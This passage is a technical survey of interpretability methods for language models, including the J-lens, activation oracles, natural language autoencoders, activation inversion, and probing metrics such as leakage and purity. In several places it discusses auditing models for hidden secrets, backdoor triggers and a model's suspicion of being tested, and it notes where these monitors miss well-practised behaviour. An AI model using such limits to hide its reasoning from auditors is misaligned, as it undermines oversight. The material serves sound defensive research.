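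Averaging over contexts makes the lens general. Strengthening "spider" raises the score of "8" in a question about how many legs a spider has, but it would raise other words in a text about silk. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes these context-specific effects with the general tendency to say "spider", and averaging leaves mostly the general tendency. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, averaging over ten sequences was enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens.

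The average gradient is also related to the estimators for labelled data. By Stein's lemma, if x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average gradient of a function g(x) equals Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)]. If g(x) is the probability that the model says a certain word, this expression is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the average activation before that word and the overall average, which is the LDA direction. A J-lens vector is therefore approximately a filter for contexts in which the model will say the word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) works out how far non-Gaussian activations and non-linear layers move the lens from the best linear readout.

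Because the vector is a gradient, adding it to an activation raises the word's score on average. The derivation does not show that the model represents the concept along that vector, so that claim needs separate evidence.

A researcher can use the J-lens to put a direction into words in two ways, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both. The first is to rank all words by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with the direction. The lowest-scoring words are useful too, because they describe the opposite end of the direction. The second is to use an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which approximates the direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. The ranking tends to fill up with near-synonyms because their vectors overlap, while the sum usually needs only one of them.

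The tuned lens, an older method, also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. In one test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to work out the unstated step "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but returned word fragments until 58% of the way through. The logit lens is still a reasonable first check because it needs only the unembedding matrix.

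### The J-space

The J-lens vectors usually span the whole residual stream, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

Like the sparse combinations that Mackey and colleagues describe, this set is a union of cones, not a subspace, because the sum of two members may need up to 2k vectors and the negative of a member generally needs negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the set nearest to that activation. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of activation variance beyond what random directions explained.

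About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but this is not a count of separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the top 25 vectors at any comma included only about six of the words it had read. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 animal words appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached, so an auditor who sees "whale" in a readout can't infer that the text mentioned a whale.

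### Evidence that models reason through the J-space

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

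Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6". This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector might already contain some of "eight", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

A harder test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each unstated step by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping it alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. This is strong evidence that, for questions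 of this type, the J-space part affects the answer more than the remainder does.

Other tasks bypass the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 answers Gabriel García Márquez. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the answer to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still writes in Spanish. It can also break lines at the right width without any numbers appearing in the readout, although numbers do appear when someone asks for the line's length.

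Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification or finding answers in a text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for flexible reasoning but can do well-practised processing without it. A well-practised bad behaviour might therefore not appear in the readout.

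### Limits of the J-lens

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two words that the reader must combine. A list of words also leaves out how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from many different thoughts about spiders. Readouts in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and it is unclear whether those layers lack such concepts or store them in a form the lens can't read. *U-Space* avoids this problem by always reading at two-thirds of the model's depth. The averaged matrix is also specific to one checkpoint. Post-training changes what appears in the J-space, so a lens from the base model may give misleading readouts on the post-trained model.

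For words longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a template lens. They collected passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, averaged the activations just before the word, and computed the LDA direction that separates these passages from the others. This worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer too early.

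A word's absence from a lens readout is only weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied two models that moved an agent through a maze. Choosing the direction word with the highest J-lens score predicted the next move with 27% and 33% balanced accuracy, where chance is 25%. Linear probes reached 80% and 50% at the positions where direction words as a group scored highest. The J-lens was therefore useful for choosing where to apply a probe, but it could not replace the probe.

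### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this positive sentiment?", and add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder after the second layer:

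h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The rescaling makes v as long as h, so the oracle can accept almost any vector, including a dictionary direction or the difference between two models' activations. It also discards v's original length, so the oracle can't use that length to distinguish a weakly present concept from a strongly present one.

The oracle was fine-tuned on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the tokens before or after the activations. One test used 20 models that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, with models that follow a secret instruction, it scored 59% against 52%.

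An oracle might answer by reconstructing the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, without learning anything more about the model. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and then gave them only a person's name. The oracles for open models identified attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. So the oracles recovered some information that was not in the text, but not reliably.

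Oracles also guess when they have little information, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores of its own oracles by up to 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversation data, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and positions, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

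### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

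1. Ask another model to summarise text snippets, and fine-tune the verbaliser and reconstructor on pairs of activations and summaries.
2. Sample several descriptions of each activation from the verbaliser.
3. Update the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions with a low error, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

The last three steps repeat throughout training. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

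The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It rose from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. Even a score of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, more than the J-space accounts for, so a description can score well and still omit the concepts that matter most for the model's reasoning.

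### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

The training objective requires only that the description identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn to turn this phrase into the typical activation for Joseon texts, so the reconstruction error will be low even though the description is often false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, and that a wrong explanation can contain that information.

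Chalnev, who developed the same method independently, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev thinks this figure mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes classified the same activations better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not communicating through word choice or order. The test does not address the King Jungjong problem, because a false statement is still false when it is accurately translated.

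They therefore checked individual claims about the input text. A substantial share were false, and the share stayed roughly flat during training. Three patterns help a reader decide what to trust:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details.
- Claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle single cases.

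These patterns come from claims that a person can check against the text. It is unknown whether they hold for claims about the model's plans or suspicions, which are the ones an auditor cares about. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) flips a claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It finds cases where reconstruction depends on wording whose content is false, so the success of a reconstructor trained together with the verbaliser is poor evidence that the verbaliser's descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* instead tests whether an outside reader, given only the description, can rank a true account above closely matched false ones.

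Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Every score rose early in training, but some later fell, so more training does not reliably help. They reduced false claims by changing the method, and also fed activations from several layers and positions into the NLA.

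NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits their use. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Auditors have mainly used NLAs to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

### Activation inversion

Activation inversion returns to example texts but writes them to order. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction v and produce a text x with a high score

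s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x)),

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t of the text. They first fine-tuned the copy on pairs of directions and matching texts, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score. Anyone can check a result by running the text through the original model, so no reconstructor is involved.

They compared the method with others on directions it had not seen in training. For the first two columns of this table, a judge model chose the direction's concept from ten options. For the last column, the method had to name the unstated step in a factual question.

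| Method | Concepts in text | Persona traits | Unstated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| J-lens, one layer | 85.3% | 71.4% | 20.7% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% | 31.5% |

Choosing among ten options is fairly easy, since a vague idea of the topic is often enough. The last column favours NLAs somewhat, because their descriptions were about four times as long as the inverted texts and had more chances to include the right word. The NLA was still ahead in a stricter version of the test, which subtracted the rate at which a judge found a wrong target. Reading the J-lens at eight layers instead of one raised its score to 41.3%.

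An inverted text shows that one input activates the direction, but other kinds of input may activate it too. The texts also resemble each other. When an explainer model described dictionary entries from inverted texts, the judge accepted only 38% of activating passages, compared with 71% when the descriptions came from corpus passages. 6.5% of the entries stayed inactive on all 64 texts written for them. Failures were common among entries for position in lists and tables, probably because one direction does not specify the layout around it. Inverted texts are best for a quick first guess, while corpus passages are better for finding how far the concept extends.

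### Checking a description

Suppose the J-lens gives "fake", "fictional" and "test" for an unknown direction. The direction might represent a suspicion that the situation is staged, or the topic of fiction. A researcher can test the first description in three steps.

1. **Predict new cases.** Write down which texts should activate the direction before measuring anything. A realistic but invented office scenario should, if the model shows other signs of suspecting a test, and a request to summarise a novel should not. Compute the projections and compare the ranking with the prediction. Then score the same texts against a description of some other direction, to see how well a wrong description does.
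2. **Intervene.** Remove the direction and predict both what will change and what will stay the same. The model should mention tests less often in its reasoning and still summarise novels normally. Removing a random direction with a similar share of the variance shows how much of the change is general damage.
3. **Compare with a second method.** Choose one that could not easily make the same mistake. An activation oracle and an NLA are both fine-tuned copies of one model and may produce the same plausible guess, so their agreement is worth less than agreement between an NLA and corpus passages.

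With an NLA, researchers can test the words of a description by editing them and changing the activation to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with an activation in Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a couplet's first line, where the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made matching changes elsewhere in it, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the activation, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another prompt, the description mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. This second result is better evidence than the first because the edited words did not name the new answer.

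Some directions may have no short description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a specific trigger. In their example, a model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. A researcher can still document such a direction by listing the texts that activate it and the outputs that change when it is removed.

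## Measuring whether the subspace holds the concept and nothing else

Even a correct description of a subspace leaves two things open: how much of the concept the model stores elsewhere, and what else the subspace holds. Naowarat and colleagues measure both with probes. They split each activation into the part inside the subspace and the remainder. On each part they train one probe for the concept and one for a second concept that the subspace should not hold, such as profession when the concept is gender. This gives four scores:

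| Score | What it measures | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept, from the part inside | Accuracy from the whole activation | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept, from the remainder | Accuracy of always guessing | Accuracy from the whole activation |
| Purity | Error rate for the second concept, from the part inside | Error rate of always guessing | Error rate from the whole activation |
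| Interference | Error rate for the second concept, from the remainder | Error rate from the whole activation | Error rate of always guessing |

Retention and purity should be high, and leakage and interference should be low. A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the best and worst cases. In a set of short biographies, guessing gender is 53.5% accurate and predicting it from BERT's activations is 99.1% accurate, so a leakage of 58.6% is only 11% of the way from the best case to the worst. For the 28 professions in the same biographies, the best and worst cases are 30.0% and 74.7%, so the same leakage would be 64% of the way.

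The scores also mean little when a probe on the whole activation predicts the concept poorly. If the model barely represents the concept, almost any subspace will have low leakage.

### Leakage in the two-class example

In the earlier example, the class averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their covariance is 0.8. A probe on the whole activation is right 95% of the time. A probe on only the component along the discriminant direction, (1, −0.8), is just as accurate, so the direction's retention is 95%.

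Removing this direction leaves the perpendicular one, (0.8, 1). The class averages of the reading 0.8x + y differ by 1.6, and its standard deviation is 1.71, so a new probe on the remainder scores 68%. Removing the difference in means instead leaves only y, which averages 1 in both classes. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess when the class averages are equal, so leakage falls to 50%. But the difference in means has a retention of only 84%.

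LEACE gets the best value for both retention and leakage. It applies the discriminant weights to the activation and subtracts along the difference in means, which gives 95% retention and 50% leakage. In Naowarat and colleagues' data, LEACE's retention was also within 0.1 points of linear discriminant analysis for all four concepts, and its leakage matched that of the estimator based on the covariance between activations and labels. Researchers who use LEACE should publish the whole projection, because someone who has only the subspace would project onto it orthogonally and get 84% retention in this example.

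### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues compared estimators on the biographies, using one BERT activation per biography. For gender subspaces, the second concept is profession, and vice versa. All figures are percentages.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
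| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession, best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

Some scores slightly beat the best case because a probe with fewer inputs overfits less.

Both estimators found a subspace from which a probe can predict gender almost perfectly. But when the logistic regression subspace is removed, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy. Reporting only retention would have made the two subspaces look equally good.

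The gender subspaces seem to hold no information about profession, but the profession subspaces do hold information about gender. A probe on LEACE's profession subspace predicts gender with 73.4% accuracy, and one on the logistic regression subspace with 86.5%. This asymmetry is largely due to the subspaces' different sizes. A gender subspace with only one direction can hardly separate 28 professions, so it gets a high purity score almost automatically. Researchers should therefore test each subspace for the other concept, and give most weight to the result for the larger subspace.

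### Why a concept can have several subspaces

Several directions can each encode the same concept. Suppose an activation has 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the concept shifts each of them by 0.5. The sum of all 100 coordinates classifies 99% of activations correctly, and the sum of either the first 50 or the last 50 classifies 96% correctly. The two smaller sums correspond to directions at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact, and leakage is 96%.

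This is why Naowarat and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about a concept's geometry from a subspace chosen only for high retention. Another subspace may hold the concept equally well but have different angles to everything else. They would first check that leakage is low. Their objection seems right, and it affects many published results, because researchers usually found such subspaces with probes.

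Different examples can also produce different directions for the same concept. Noël split the variance among 36 directions built from different ways of announcing a test or an ordinary request. Of this variance, 27.3% was common to all the directions, 39.9% depended on the wording of the test, and 31.5% depended on the wording of the ordinary request. Each direction may capture part of a larger subspace, or the directions may mostly represent the wording. Measuring retention on new wordings would help distinguish these possibilities.

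Redundancy also limits what a probe can show about behaviour. The model may use one copy of the information while the probe reads another, and only an intervention can show which copy the model uses.

### Speech sounds and speakers

Naowarat and colleagues tested how well LEACE's guarantee of zero leakage holds on new data. They used HuBERT, a model that turns recorded speech into activations of 768 numbers. The two concepts were the speaker and the phone (the speech sound at a given moment, with 39 classes). They fitted the subspaces on 40 speakers and trained and tested the probes on 40 others.

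The phone subspace had 82.6% retention, close to the best case of 87.8%, but its leakage was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% from guessing. The speaker subspace did much worse, with 48.9% retention against a best case of 79.9%, and 54.4% leakage compared with 2.7% from guessing. Fitting the speaker subspace on the probe's own training data reduced leakage to the guessing rate of 2.7%, as the theorem predicts.

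The guarantee fails because LEACE makes the class averages equal only in the sample used to fit it. The averages differ again in new recordings, more so when the speakers are also new, and a probe trained on those recordings can use the difference.

Naowarat and colleagues then fitted the speaker subspace on 1,172 people and varied its size:

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
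|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Best case | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

At 700 dimensions, retention and leakage look excellent, but the subspace includes 91% of the space's dimensions, and a probe can read phones from it almost as well as from the full activation. No size in the table gives both low leakage and high purity. Changing the layer did not help either, since HuBERT's early layers had higher speaker retention but also higher leakage.

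### Random subspaces and untrained models

A 40-dimensional subspace can score well just because of its size. The simplest check is to compute the same scores for random subspaces of the same size. In HuBERT, random subspaces matched to the 39 phone classes had an average retention of 57.9%, more than seven times the guessing rate. LEACE's retention was clearly higher, at 82.6%.

The check can also show that a high retention score isn't specific to the subspace at all. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the biography experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict profession. LEACE's profession subspace had a retention of 84.4%, while random subspaces of the same size and the whole activation both had 84.1%. The random subspaces did this well because fine-tuning had made profession readable from almost any 28 directions.

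Measuring interference also requires a random baseline, because removing many dimensions does damage regardless of what they represent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* tested whether the 35 rounds of INLP removed subtler traces of gender than a single projection does, and attributed the additional changes to the loss of dimensions.

Another baseline is a probe's score on an untrained model. Méloux and colleagues trained probes for part of speech on BERT and on copies of BERT with random weights, using 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Training Pythia 160M, a small open language model, only slightly improved how well a linear probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. An untrained network's activations still contain information about the input words, which is often enough to predict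 a label. This baseline therefore matters most for claims that the model learned a representation. A monitor that only needs to detect a concept can work even if the untrained model scores well.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that has nothing to do with the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might have tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

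| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units recovered much of the selectivity, but dropout, the most common way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help.

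Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a model represents a concept, although *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially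 on a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and subtracting it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

The random labels should preserve any shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from an activation. Some token positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. Shuffling all the labels together would have removed the shortcut from the control and made the real probes look better than they were. All 50 real probes beat the same-position control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5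 7B.

A difference in means also needs a control, even though it cannot memorise. Noël re-examined Archit Manek's published scores for how well four Qwen2.5 models recognise tests. The scores were based on a direction that averaged the differences over 204 pairs of prompts. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences, which removes the meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure, and scored the resulting directions in the same way. They reached 70–116% of the published scores.

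The meaningless directions score so well partly because the published score is the best from any of a model's 24 to 36 layers, and because it measures only how far the AUC is from 0.5, so an AUC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. A score of 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.190, while its meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another. Noël concludes only that this score cannot show that the models recognise tests, not that they fail to. Any study that picks the best layer should pick it again for every shuffled direction.

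### An information-based measure

Purity covers only the second concept that someone thought to test. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* replaces that concept with the model's next word. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the concept's value, X the next word, H the activation and H_in the part inside the subspace, the paper defines

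containment = 1 − I(X; H_in | C) / I(X; H | C).

The numerator measures how much more the subspace tells us about the next word once we know the concept's value. For example, if the concept is verbal number and we know that a plural verb comes next, the subspace should not help us choose between "walk" and "go". If it gives no such additional information, containment is 1. The name can be confusing because Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" for high retention with low leakage, while the measure here is closer to purity.

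In the paper's tests on one-dimensional subspaces found with LEACE, containment for verbal number was 0.87 in GPT-2 Large and 0.78 in Llama 2. The average over all the concepts was 0.77, so on average a single direction carried almost a quarter of the information unrelated to the concept that helps predict the next word. Even a one-dimensional subspace can therefore hold much more than the concept, probably because the concept is correlated with many others.

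To avoid counting such correlations as leakage, the paper recombines the two parts of independently drawn activations, as described earlier. For most of the restaurant-review concepts, erasure looked much more complete after this step. Some of what an ordinary probe finds in the remainder is therefore a correlated concept, so high leakage does not always mean that the estimator missed part of the target.

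The measure leaves out information that affects only later words, and its estimates are noisy. In Llama 2, the estimated share of other information that survived erasure was 1.05, although it should not exceed 1.

### Why right angles are weak evidence

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so a right angle between two concepts' directions is weak evidence that a model represents the concepts separately. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* checked Park and colleagues' results for Gemma 2B with this in mind.

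Park and colleagues had found that the vector for a category such as "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". The critics used the same code and found similar right angles between the vectors for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. They also found them for categories made of random objects, and in an unembedding matrix that had never been trained.

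Part of the cause is whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and whitening makes their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. We can define a meaningless category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and represent it by the average of their vectors. The dot products of this average with a and with itself are both 1/3, so the vector from "blegg" to a is perpendicular to "blegg". A real vocabulary has more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately, but this is enough to produce the published patterns.

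Park and colleagues later showed that the right angle between "animal" and (mammal − animal) disappears when a random vector r replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues point out that it would disappear whatever the model represents. The vector for "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to r, so the dot product of (mammal − r) with r is about −‖r‖², which is far from zero. A better baseline repeats the whole procedure with meaningless categories.

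Other angles can also be by-products of the method. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that three vectors of similar length that sum to zero lie about 120 degrees apart. Subtracting the overall mean from the averages of three equally common classes always makes them sum to zero, so if the resulting vectors have similar lengths, their even spacing follows from the subtraction and is not a finding about the model.

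*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that two directions can be perpendicular without carrying separate information. In the example with 100 coordinates, the two sums correspond to perpendicular directions, but their readings have a correlation of 0.76 because both respond to the same concept.

Earlier studies estimated phone and speaker subspaces from the principal components of class averages and found them nearly at right angles in several speech models. But when Naowarat and colleagues used that estimator on HuBERT, a probe could identify phones from the speaker subspace with 61.3% accuracy, slightly better than from a random subspace of the same size (57.7%). When they used LEACE instead, the accuracy was 11.7%. Purity and interference measure separation directly, so researchers who claim separation should report them and treat the angle as a supplement.

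### What to report

1. The accuracy of a probe on the whole activation and of always guessing the most common label, for both concepts.
2. All four scores, with separate data for fitting the subspace, training the probes and testing them. If new classes will appear in use, the test data should contain new classes.
3. The same scores for at least one other estimator, and for several random subspaces of equal size.
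4. The score after shuffling the labels within groups that share the suspected shortcut, with the layer chosen afresh for each shuffle.
5. The score on an untrained copy of the model, if the claim is that training created the representation.
6. For any claim about angles, the angles that the same procedure gives for meaningless categories.

In the table below, "good" means close to the best case, so good leakage is low leakage.

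| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Good retention, good leakage | The subspace holds nearly all the linearly readable information about the concept. It may hold other concepts too. |
| Good retention, poor leakage | The model stores the concept redundantly, or a correlated concept remains outside. Other subspaces may serve equally well. |
| Poor retention, good leakage | Reading the concept requires both parts together, or the whole activation barely represents it. |
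| Poor retention, poor leakage | The estimator missed much of the concept, or fitted only the classes in its sample. |
| Good retention, equal to random subspaces | The concept is readable almost everywhere, so retention says nothing about this subspace. |
| Poor purity, good interference | The subspace also holds the second concept, which has copies elsewhere. A monitor may give false alarms, but erasure does little harm. |
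| Good purity, poor interference | Removing the subspace damages the second concept even though the subspace alone does not reveal it. Compare with removing a random subspace of equal size. |
| Poor purity, poor interference | The two concepts share directions, or they are correlated in the data. Test again on examples that balance them. |

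## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

A subspace can score well on retention, leakage, purity and interference and still have no effect on what the model writes, because probes only measure what someone can read from an activation. To find out whether the model uses the subspace, a researcher has to change the activation within it and check whether the output changes.

### Why readable information can go unused

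A probe can succeed on a subspace that the model doesn't use, most simply because the subspace has no effect through any later weights. An MLP's hidden neurons, for example, affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix, whose result is added to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on anything that follows. A probe on the hidden neurons can use those dimensions as easily as the others.

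In the residual stream, by contrast, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found no direction after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that all later components ignore. But the model may carry a concept for some purpose other than the behavior being tested, or the concept may be readable only because it is correlated with the words of the prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites an example from Konrad and colleagues, who could read moral framing from a pretrained model with a linear probe. The direction for framing was nearly at right angles to the one that determined the model's moral judgments, and it had no measurable effect on them.

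### Ablation, steering and patching

Let the columns of U be k directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that UUᵀh is the projection of the activation h onto the subspace. The three standard interventions are:

- Ablation, which removes some or all of the projection: h′ = h − λUUᵀh. With λ = 1, nothing remains inside the subspace.
- Steering, which adds a vector v with a chosen strength α: h′ = h + αv.
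- Patching, which replaces the projection with its value from another run: h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base).

For example, the activation (4, 2) has the value 4 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Full ablation turns it into (1.6, −1.2), and steering with α = 2 gives (5.2, 3.6). If the source run has the value 3 along this direction, patching gives (3.4, 1.2).

Ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the subspace. Setting the reading along a direction to 0 can produce an unusual activation, for example if the reading is normally 9 for one class and 11 for the other. Subtracting only the deviation from the average, UUᵀ(h − μ), avoids this. A null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace, because the model may have a copy of the information elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which do little for a task until a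 researcher ablates the components that normally perform it.

Steering tests whether the subspace *can* produce the behaviour, so it provides the least evidence about whether the model ordinarily uses the subspace. As Yao and colleagues argued about the refusal direction, success with either steering or ablation does not confirm a claim based on the other.

Patching tests the most specific prediction, that the model should respond as if the concept had the source run's value and everything else in the prompt had stayed the same. The test can mislead even though both values come from real runs.

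### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues show the problem in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. An input x gives the hidden values h = (x, 0, x). The output is (0, 2, 1)·h, twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The whole signal goes through the third unit, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is always 0.

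Now suppose we patch from a run with input x′ along the diagonal of the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs have the values x′/√2 and x/√2 along v, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units:

h′ = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The third unit, the only one the network normally uses, still has its old value of 1, but someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along the diagonal.

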